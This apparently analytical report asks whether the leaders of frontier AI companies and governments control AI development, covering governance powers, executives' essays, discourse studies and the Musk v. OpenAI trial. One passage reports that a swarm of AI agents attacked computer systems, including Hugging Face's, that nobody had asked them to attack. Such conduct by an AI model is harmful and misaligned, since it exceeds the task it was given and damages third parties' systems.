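# Do the people who decide about frontier AI control it? Their psychology, their ideology and the evidence

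## Who decides about frontier AI, and what it would mean to control it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI build them, and Chinese developers compete with all five. A company trains a new model in a training run, which processes enormous quantities of text and other data on many thousands of specialised chips. The long first stage is called pretraining. Once the model exists, the company decides whether to sell access to it, what safeguards to put around it, and whether to use it to build the next one.

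A few dozen executives, directors, investors and officials make the decisions about frontier AI or can overturn them. Many of them call the technology dangerous, and several have asked for a slower pace. Observers disagree about how much these people control. Pillay (2025) wrote in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* that, with Washington showing little interest in regulation, the decisions of private-sector leaders "matter more than ever". The leadership scholar Kellerman wrote in *Looking for Leaders in the AI “Space”* that by August 2026 AI was "steering us in directions that no one can predict or control".

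Part of this disagreement is about what "control" means. Kellerman cited as evidence a news headline about AI that its handlers could not contain, which concerns control over a finished AI system. Control over development is the power to start, steer, slow or stop building a technology. A company could control all its own models and still be unable to slow the industry.

The two kinds of control would merge under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that once AI does all of the research, better training and algorithms yield more and better automated researchers, which then improve training and algorithms again. He cited OpenAI's prediction that the necessary capabilities might exist within 18 months, and his own guess ranged from several months to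 several years. This loop is one route to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, and it would leave people less time to change course.

### Four powers

One willing founder with money can start a frontier AI company. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, announced he was leaving to found Discovery Loop, which aims to build AI models that improve themselves with little or no human help. Google is investing in the company and will sell it computing power, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026).

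Steering means choosing what to build and with what safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) bases his case for building AI at all on this power. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Steering also includes more ordinary decisions, such as Google's recent decision to disband the team behind AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, and move some of the staff to other work.

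Slowing AI development postpones its goal without changing it. Anthropic, for example, moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

Stopping AI can mean cancelling one training run, closing a company's whole programme, or halting the field. People who say that AI "cannot be stopped" seldom say which they mean. Someone with complete power over a single run may have almost none over the field.

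### Who holds them

**Chief executives and founders** have the most direct control over their own companies, though the extent varies. Sam Altman runs OpenAI under a board. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, whose stock-market listing concentrated power with him, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* noted. At Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei shares power with six co-founders. A company owned by the seven holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, who had led the laboratory since 2010, became chairman in August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports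 to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

**Boards** can in principle overrule all this. Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the final say on whether the company releases a new model. This veto applies to release, but a company can use a model in its own research long before the public sees it. At Anthropic, an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, so it would have to act through the directors it appoints.

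Such powers had limits in practice when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. The directors had the legal right to remove him but lacked the support of the people whose money and labour the company needed. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's employees, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed for his return, and he had his job back within five days.

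**Investors and cloud partners** have more influence than their votes suggest, because the terms of their funding can set a company's direction before any shareholder votes. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2024 without a seat on its nonprofit board, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. Later that year, other investors provided $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business, which it did in October 2025. Google plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, a direct competitor, with $30 billion depending on performance milestones.

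**Chip suppliers**, above all Nvidia, decide which customers get scarce processors and when, so they can speed up or delay a particular company. They want to sell chips. *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (Big Technology, 2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly rebuked Amodei when he called for limits on chip exports to China.

**Senior researchers** can leave and take a research programme with them. Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. Those who stay have less power over what their company does. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. The companies have continued training, with delays.

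**Heads of government and their advisers** are the only people here who can bind every company in a country at once. They can restrict chip exports, and they could require companies to get permission for training, as Amodei has proposed. State officials can also constrain companies, as when OpenAI needed an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could restructure. In Washington, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large firms obtain to burden smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen observed that by 2 December 2026 the year's appeals for limits had produced a voluntary accord but no new laws. A president who wanted limits would still need an agreement to bind companies in China.

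### One person's power and the group's

Amodei could postpone Anthropic's next training run by six weeks, and Altman could postpone OpenAI's, but neither could delay the other's. In a memo for OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that in September they had paused training and evaluation of their most capable models, that this had put them at a real competitive disadvantage, and that they make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards.

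"No one can stop this" can therefore mean two things. One is that no single person can, which is close to obvious, because if one company withdraws, the others still have their chips and staff. The other is that all the decision-makers acting together could not, which is a far stronger claim and needs separate evidence. Five chief executives, their main suppliers and two governments could together halt most frontier training if they agreed and could check on one another. The fact that none of them can do it alone does not show whether they could reach such an agreement.

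Public statements often blur the difference between being unable to stop and not wanting to. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is a claim about power and "undesirable" is a claim about what he wants, and not wanting to stop doesn't show that he can't. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks him whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. A yes would mean that the other parties are his obstacle, while a no would mean that he prefers to continue even without that obstacle.

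### Riding the tiger

People in this position often use the old image of riding a tiger. The Chinese saying is *qí hǔ nán xià*, "riding a tiger, it is hard to get off". According to the Shanghai government's *Chinese idioms related to animals* (2024), it describes someone in a tricky situation who cannot back out and has to see it through.

Accounts of the proverb's origin differ. 5000yan's *骑虎难下 (Riding a Tiger, Hard to Dismount)* traces it to the biography of Wen Qiao in the *Book of Jin*, an official dynastic history. In AD 328 the general Su Jun rebelled against the Eastern Jin dynasty and seized the capital. Tao Kan, a commander on the loyal side, lost heart and wanted to take his troops home. Wen Qiao persuaded him to stay, saying, in Tingroom's (2014) English version, "We are riding a tiger and it is hard to dismount". *Learn Chinese* (2014) instead attributes the proverb to the wife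 of Yang Jian, regent in the last years of the Northern Zhou dynasty, who warned him that he could only continue. Taipei Times' *Chinese practice* (2016) derives it from a line by the poet Li Bai, but he wrote in the eighth century, long after both episodes.

In the two older stories, the riders cannot safely get off, but they still choose where to go. After Tao Kan agreed to stay, Wen Qiao planned an attack by land and water, and the campaign ended with Su Jun dead. Yang Jian took the throne and founded a dynasty.

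Harry Truman opened the second volume of his *Memoirs* (Truman, 1956) by comparing the American presidency to riding a tiger: "A man has to keep riding or be swallowed." This wording is from WIST's *Quotations by* page on Truman; O'Toole (2013), in *Ancient wisdom, or my own?*, found "keep on riding" in a printed collection. Few people who quote the line include the next sentence, in which Truman says that a president either stays constantly on top of events or soon finds events on top of him. On this account, a president can steer events, but only without rest. Truman had also left office unharmed by the time he wrote, because his term had ended and the constitution supplied a successor.

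George Ball used the image of riding a tiger for a different warning. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Ball, then under secretary of state, sent a long memorandum on Vietnam to three senior colleagues on 5 October 1964. It set out four options: carry on as before, take over the war, bomb the North, or work for a political settlement. Historians usually quote its warning that, once on the tiger's back, the United States could not be sure of picking the place to dismount. Years later, in an interview for the Boston broadcaster WGBH, Ball recalled going further with President Johnson. He said he had told Johnson that each American move would provoke a move from the other side, so Johnson would lose more and more control as the war grew: "we were in effect riding a tiger". Ball concluded that the president should get out while he could.

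The image combines two claims, that leaving is hard and that the rider does not steer, and either can be true without the other. Tao Kan could not easily leave, yet he and Wen Qiao directed the campaign. A researcher at an AI company may be able to resign tomorrow for a better salary and have no say in what the company builds. When a chief executive argues that quitting the race would only hand the lead to someone worse, he gives a reason for staying in it but does not show that he has no control over its direction.

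### Ideology, psychology and what would count as evidence

This report uses "ideology" neutrally, to mean a set of shared beliefs about what AI is, what it is for and who ought to have it. It uses "psychology" to mean how a person comes to hold such beliefs and why they do or don't act on them, including the effects of ambition, fear, holding power and wanting to justify past choices. A single quotation is not enough to establish a person's ideology or psychology.

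An exchange from October 2025 shows why. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in an essay: "We are growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand." Sacks accused him of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from long experience of corporate talk that Clark and Amodei were sincere. He also reported the commentator Liron Shapira's view that Anthropic's staff are truly worried but that the company also benefits from presenting safety as a problem. Clark's sentence fits all three readings. More material narrows the range of plausible readings but doesn't leave only one. Big Technology's profile of Amodei drew on more than two dozen interviews, and still reported that some in Silicon Valley see him as a safety-minded visionary and others as a man who wants to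 shut out the competition.

Conduct is better evidence if one knows what to look for. A decision-maker has control if events would have gone differently with someone else in the same post. Nobody can rerun history to check this, but some observations are evidence for or against it.

| What to observe | Suggests steering | Suggests being carried along |
|---|---|---|
| A company changes its leader | Pace or priorities change too | The successor keeps the same course |
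| Leaders disagree about the danger | They build different things at different speeds | They behave alike |
| A decision to slow down costs money or a lead | The leader holds to it under pressure | The leader reverses it when a rival gains |
| One company holds back | Rivals follow, or leave the gap open | Rivals fill the gap and the field moves as fast as before |
| Most leaders ask for a common limit | They get one, or adopt one themselves | They go on asking and go on building |

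The bottom row needs careful reading, because if companies ask for a law and a government refuses, someone in the government has still made a choice.

Anthropic's six-week delay shows how hard such observations can be to make. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training begins. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus listed caution as a risk to investors, and five weeks later Amodei publicly presented the delay as a first step towards the rules he wanted. The cost of the delay is equally hard to measure. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that same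 day, so the price does not show how investors valued the delay.

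## What executives say they believe: essays, speeches and interviews

The people who run AI companies write a good deal about why they build AI. Between 14 and 28 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, Jensen Huang, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg each published a proposal for handling superintelligence, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* compared their fears. Huang and Zuckerberg feared that a few gatekeepers would control the technology. Amodei feared that dangerous capabilities would spread faster than companies or governments could contain them. All four wanted powerful AI to exist, but they disagreed about who should have it and who should check it first.

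### Building carefully because others will build anyway

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also thinks that a careful developer who declines to build it may only leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". This is a version of the replaceability argument, which holds that abstaining is useless or harmful because someone less careful would build the technology instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's answer as a "middle way", in which the company builds carefully, succeeds commercially and gets AI companies to compete on safety.

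Amodei calls this competition the "Race to the Top", and in his November essay he explained how he thinks it works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't say how often this has happened or name any of the practices. He also concedes that the strategy partly works against itself, because a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' practices but also speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic has lowered the total risk depends on which effect is larger, and Amodei cites the company's track record but measures neither effect.

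Two developments in 2026 moved him towards slowing down. He wrote in September that AI systems had been doing more of the work of building their successors since about the summer. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He now argues for pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.

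### Abundance through acceleration, later qualified

Sam Altman's published views have moved further than Amodei's. In a 2015 essay, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to TimesLIVE. Later that year he and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, which they thought was the most trustworthy structure for building such a system. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they later decided it was safest to give many people access to AI, so that users would get used to it and find its flaws early.

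In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is safer than a sudden one. The company defines AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It reasoned that a developer should release a series of weaker systems and correct its mistakes while the stakes are low. On this view, releasing products early serves both the company's commercial interest and its duty to the public. OpenAI also said it would "operate as if these risks are existential", meaning as if they threatened humanity's survival.

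By September 2024 Altman was emphasizing prosperity. In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words, he predicted that everyone's life could become better than anyone's is now. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, found one sentence in the essay where Altman concedes serious risks in general terms, and a paragraph where he tells readers not to worry much about lost jobs.

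In 2026 Altman again qualified his optimism. In *Our principles* (2026), he still expected flourishing "at a level that is currently difficult to imagine", but warned that this was not guaranteed. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) reported his worry that a handful of companies or people would end up in control. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", which TechRadar used as a headline. In a post on 30 November, he called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, writing, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more" (NDTV Profit, 2026).

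He was blunter in an interview that month, saying that he did not want to be a Labrador, a well-kept pet with no say in its own life. He also said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so those were the four years when his own company did most to set the pace. He still expects abundance but no longer argues that speed is the safe way to reach it.

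### Techno-optimism and effective accelerationism

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposes slowing technology at all. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he declares that "everything good is downstream of growth". Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) reconstruct his argument in *The Stories We Govern By*: growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but only technology can supply it without limit, so anyone who slows technology slows every other improvement too. Andreessen names the precautionary principle as an enemy. This is the rule that society should hold back a technology until someone has shown that it is safe.

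His manifesto is close to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began on social media in 2022 and whose name plays on "effective altruism". Its followers consider it a moral duty to speed up technological change. They do not need the image of riding the tiger, because they see no reason to get off. They welcome the idea that AI is unstoppable, whereas Amodei uses a similar idea to justify taking part in something he considers dangerous.

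### Market and liability as sufficient brakes

In reply to Amodei's September essay, Zuckerberg said that competition and legal liability already give each company enough reason to train its models at a safe pace. He also said that every laboratory can make sure it does so, even if it has to slow down alone. Few executives claim this much individual control. Amodei and Altman say they need rules that also bind their rivals.

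Nvidia's Huang holds a similar view on law. He told CBS that existing rules on cybersecurity and damages should come first, and that there is a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. In July he had also argued for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, saying they give more people the tools to defend against attacks. Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a protection against rule by a few companies and governments.

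Liability discourages ordinary carelessness, but courts award damages after the harm, and no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Openness has a related problem, as Axios pointed out in its survey of the July proposals, because the maker of a dangerous model cannot monitor or recall it once people have downloaded it.

### Musk's alarm and Hassabis's science

Elon Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his competitors. In 2015 he signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and in 2023 he backed a call for a six-month halt to AI development. He founded xAI that same year to build frontier models, and said at its launch that he would pause advanced AI if he could but did not think a pause was realistic. When Amodei proposed pacing in September 2026, Musk posted "Dario is right". Musk's position resembles Amodei's but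 is less fully argued, because Amodei offers an account of how his company's participation makes other companies safer.

Hassabis has long described AI as a tool for science. DeepMind was founded to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and he shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. This outlook gives him a reason to want powerful AI eventually but a weaker reason to want to build it first, since a cure helps a patient just as much whichever company finds it. So he is comfortable with outside checks. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body, funded by industry and supervised by the federal government, to test models before release. In September he said that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forwards", with details still to settle.

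Musk and Hassabis are harder to study than Altman or Amodei. In March 2025, Pérez-Urbina (2025), for *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, searched for essays, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words on technology and society that AI leaders had published since 2017, and found none by either man. Short posts seldom include the reasoning behind a position.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and the "TESCREAL" thesis

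Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many are also longtermists, who hold that the far future deserves great moral weight because far more people may live then than live now. If they are right, even a small reduction in the chance of human extinction is worth a great deal, and AI becomes a leading cause for donors to fund.

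The movement influenced the industry partly through money. Jaan Tallinn, who funds research on threats to humanity's survival, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then effective altruism's best-known donor, led the next round. The movement also supplied vocabulary, such as "existential risk", that executives now use whether or not they accept the philosophy. Both of Amodei's 2026 essays on pacing open with disease and his family's experience of it, not with future generations.

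Two people can both accept longtermism and still vote differently on whether to halt AGI development. Pérez-Urbina notes that longtermism can lead a person to oppose AGI as a danger to all future people, or to regard it as necessary for humanity's long-term future.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that a wider bundle of ideas drives the race to build AGI. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements look forward to people using technology to outgrow human biology or spread through space. "Rationalism" here means an online community with a strong interest in AI risk. Gebru and Torres say the seven share members and an ancestry in twentieth-century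 eugenics. In their view, people who promise utopia and people who predict extinction belong to the same tradition, because both treat AGI as the pivotal event in history.

Critics reply that the acronym groups together people who disagree on nearly every practical question. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, objects that the thesis works like a conspiracy theory and ignores the left-wing side of these movements. Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison supports part of this reply, although they did not set out to test the thesis. They examined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group with roots in the rationalist community that wants a worldwide "off-switch" for AI development, alongside Andreessen, who wants development unrestrained. Because the category includes both, knowing that someone belongs to it is little help in predicting what they will do when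 they run a company.

The thesis is more useful as history, because it helps explain why a small group took superintelligence seriously in 2015, when few computer scientists did. It explains less about Huang or Zuckerberg, whose arguments concern markets, law and access. The origin of an idea also does not show whether the idea is true, or whether the person now repeating it believes it.

### How the inevitability claim changed

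The inevitability claim holds that advanced AI will come whatever any person, company or country decides. Executives have seldom made it without qualification. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever", and gave the size of the benefits as the reason. Large benefits make a halt less desirable, but they make it less possible only if people who expect those benefits will keep trying to get them. The statement also covers only a permanent stop, and in the same document OpenAI expected that developers would need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures".

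Three months later Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave fuller reasons in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They argued that superintelligence would bring enormous benefits, that it cost less to build every year, that the number of builders was growing, and that it was "inherently part of the technological path we are on". Stopping it would therefore take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. Falling cost is the best of these reasons, because governments can watch a few giant data centres but would struggle to watch thousands of small ones. The remark about the technological path only restates the conclusion that superintelligence would be hard to stop.

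The three authors then proposed an international agency with powers to inspect large AI projects and restrict their use, which they thought could work by tracking computing power and energy. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability. These proposals weaken their own case, because while frontier training still needs giant data centres, an agency able to enforce a low cap could enforce a cap of zero by the same means. Their argument therefore shows only that a halt would become harder to maintain as costs fell, not that nobody could impose one.

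Amodei made a different argument in a September 2026 essay. He said the 2023 calls for a pause "made little sense" because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He said there was a great deal to learn from current models. This argument addresses whether a pause would have been useful, but not whether one was possible. It also leaves out a benefit that Amodei mentions in the same essay, that extra time would let society deliberate about how to use AI. Legislators could have used the time that way in 2023 too, however weak the models were.

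In November, he insisted that companies must slow down but still rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. The benefits and developers' ability to build AI safely are only reasons to think a halt undesirable. Rivalry with authoritarian states could also make a halt infeasible, but only if those states would refuse to join it. He added in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, which assumes that the company could stop.

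Altman and Brockman went further at the end of that month. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, they wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future, and they asked every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported that Altman had written earlier in November that keeping people in control "should ultimately constrain AI progress". In 2023 he and Brockman had described superintelligence as part of the path the world was on, but by late 2026 they were describing it as something that their company, at least, might decline to build.

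The promise is conditional, and the condition is hard to check. OpenAI would have to conclude that a particular system threatened human control and then hold back while its rivals carried on, and nobody outside the company has yet seen it face that choice. Even so, what these executives say has changed since 2023, when they described slowing down as something they might consider one day. Several of them now say it is needed, though none of these statements endorses an unconditional, permanent halt.

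### What the discourse studies found

Three recent studies use discourse analysis to look for patterns in such texts. This method examines how a text's wording and structure present some choices as natural and leave others out.

Barkett compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long. He asked how they build a "sociotechnical imaginary", a publicly performed vision of a good future that technology will make possible, and found four rhetorical moves in both.

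- **Self-exemption.** The writer distances himself from prophecy and then prophesies. Amodei says that he dislikes leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict a doubled human lifespan and the cure of most disease.
- **Teleological naturalisation.** The writer presents AI as the next stage of history. Altman goes from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an "Intelligence Age", and sums up years of contested research and investment as "deep learning worked".
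- **Qualified acknowledgment.** The writer admits a risk and at once explains why optimism survives it.
- **Implicit indispensability.** The writer describes a future that only companies like his own can deliver, while hardly mentioning the company.

Altman and Amodei lead rival firms with different cultures and have reason to sound different, yet their essays share a structure. Barkett infers that the position they hold shapes what they write. He concedes that imitation, coordination and common market pressures may explain part of the resemblance.

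Two essays are weak evidence for this conclusion. To make the comparison fair, Barkett chose texts of the same genre, from the same weeks and for the same general audience, which also guarantees some similarity. He has no comparison group. A hospital's fundraising appeal might contain all four moves, since it too may describe a grave problem, a hopeful future and an institution able to connect them. Some of his readings are also strained. As evidence that Amodei treats history as having a fixed direction, he quotes Amodei saying that humanity was heading towards democracy "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Amodei disclaims inevitability there, and he is writing about democracy, not the arrival of AGI.

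Pérez-Urbina worked with a larger set and counted. He identified 19 executives and investors with the most power over AI, collected 32 texts and chose 14, two each by Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. He was looking for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complicated social problems. He labelled individual sentences as supporting or opposing it, gave each label a weight of one or two, and adjusted for the length of the text. Two scores follow:

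adherence = PRO − ANTI

balance = min(PRO, ANTI) / (PRO + ANTI)

PRO and ANTI are the weighted totals per thousand words. A text with a PRO total of 10 and an ANTI total of 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. Adherence above zero means the text leans towards the doctrine. Balance ranges from zero for a wholly one-sided text to one half for an even one.

Ten of the 14 texts described a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable engine of progress. In 13 of the 14, the author acknowledged a risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. The exception, Andreessen's manifesto, acknowledged no risk. The authors differed widely. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy scored strongly against the doctrine, while Altman's 2024 essay scored strongly for it. Five of the seven authors were closer to the doctrine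 in their later text than in their earlier one.

The counts make the judgments easier to inspect but no less subjective. Pérez-Urbina devised the labels and weights himself and reports no second coder, so nobody knows whether another reader would have labelled the sentences the same way. His scheme counts a rebuttal of a critic as support for the doctrine even when the rebuttal is correct, and a proposed technical remedy as support even when the problem is technical. These rules account for part of the 13-out-of-14 result.

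The evidence for the apparent trend is even weaker, because two texts per person are too few to establish a trend. Amodei's first text was a speech about safety rules and his second was an essay about benefits, so his score would probably have risen whatever he believed. Pérez-Urbina himself warns that such differences may reflect the audience and occasion. His collection also ends in early 2025, so it misses the turn towards caution in 2026.

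Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos, one per camp: a statement by MIRI, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of DAIR, which concentrates on harms that AI already does to marginalised people. They conclude that all three treat the future as fixed unless society adopts the remedy each proposes. But a future that people can change by acting is not fixed, and MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt makes sense only if a halt is possible. No frontier AI company wrote any of the three texts, so urgent talk about a narrowing future is also common outside those companies, and Barkett's explanation, which relies on the executives' position, cannot fully explain it.

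### Whom the inevitability claim serves

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, wrote in the magazine *Noema* that "the loudest prophets of superintelligence are those building the very systems they warn against". He calls the prophecy "a strategy for power". According to the long extracts in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he thinks the prophecy is self-fulfilling. In his account, investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies that seem to be building the future, and governments hold off regulating for fear of handicapping their own firms. Each of these responses brings AGI nearer and leaves fewer resources for other kinds of AI.

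The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the industry, makes a similar case. Its researchers write that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company fails to build it, another will, and that this gives governments an excuse to do nothing. They say warnings of extinction also portray AI as immensely powerful, which attracts investment and encourages an arms race with China. Part of their case is dated, because it relied on an early 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and Amodei's account of 2026 describes much faster progress since. Their point about who gains does not depend on that forecast, because people can profit from making a claim even if it is true.

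The obvious reply is that warnings also hurt the people who issue them. Amodei says his have brought accusations of hype and "doomerism". When he called for a slower pace in a September 2026 essay, President Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and the Chinese state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a scheme to hold China back. OpenAI says it lost ground by pausing in September, and has decided to publish a commercially sensitive measure of its models' progress.

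Both sides tend to conflate the prediction that AGI is coming soon with the warning that it is dangerous and that governments should limit it. The prediction attracts capital and staff, but the warning invites regulation, which most companies try to avoid. O'Sullivan's charge is therefore stronger against the prediction than against the call for limits. The charge against the call for limits is somewhat stronger if Sacks is right that Amodei's plan amounts to regulatory capture.

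### Belief, strategy or position

Executives may say these things because they believe them, because saying them benefits them, or because anyone in their position would end up saying them. As with Jack Clark's essay, the first two explanations can both be true. A safety practice that Amodei values for its own sake also helps him recruit. But the three explanations lead to different expectations, and some of the record is relevant to them.

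Sincere beliefs should appear before there is anything to gain from them and persist when they conflict with the holder's interests. Altman's 2015 warning and Amodei's 2016 research on AI risks both predate their companies' products. This is good evidence that their worry was sincere at the start, but weaker evidence about what they believe today, because running a company for a decade can change what a person is willing to recognize.

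If strategy explains the statements, they should shift with the speaker's interests, and some have. In 2017 Altman explained OpenAI's nonprofit form by saying "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the company's restructuring, quoted the remark back at him. In 2020 Pichai wrote about regulation that would secure safety, fairness and accountability. In February 2025, just after a new American administration had made AI leadership its priority, he wrote about policy that avoids "stymying innovation". Huang's confidence in existing law serves the interests of his company, which sells chips to everyone. The calls for a slower pace in 2026 fit this explanation less well, because Amodei, Altman and Musk made them while the president was rejecting new limits.

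If executives' jobs explain what they say, people with similar jobs should say similar things. Zuckerberg and Amodei both run frontier AI companies, face the same competition and buy the same chips, yet one says that every company can pace itself and the other says that pacing needs common rules. Barkett gets around this by limiting his claim to firms that stress safety and court policymakers, but the claim then covers only the two firms he started from. A fairer test would follow people as they change jobs. Koray Kavukcuoglu now has Hassabis's former job at Google DeepMind. If his public statements came to resemble Hassabis's more than his own earlier ones, that would be stronger evidence that the job shapes what executives say.

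Applying these tests to public statements has limited value, because executives write them for investors, employees and governments as well as for general readers. It would be more useful to know what they told colleagues about the same decision at the time, when they expected no one else to read it.

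## What emails, court records and insiders' accounts show

Much of what we know about how OpenAI began became public through a lawsuit between its founders. Elon Musk, who co-founded the company in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years, later sued it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. The case made years of the founders' emails public. The founders were trying to recruit, reassure or outmanoeuvre one another, so the emails are not neutral, but they did not write them for the public.

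### What the court decided

The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to agree that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said substantial evidence supported the finding. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

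This verdict is about timing. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors also never reached the question of whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its obligations, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted unfairly by trying to hire away its employees for a rival business.

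Each side's claims about the other's greed or ambition are still allegations. The emails are better evidence because they record what the founders wrote at the time. But each side chose which emails to publicise, and a damaging message may look different alongside emails that neither side had reason to publicise.

### Fear of Google

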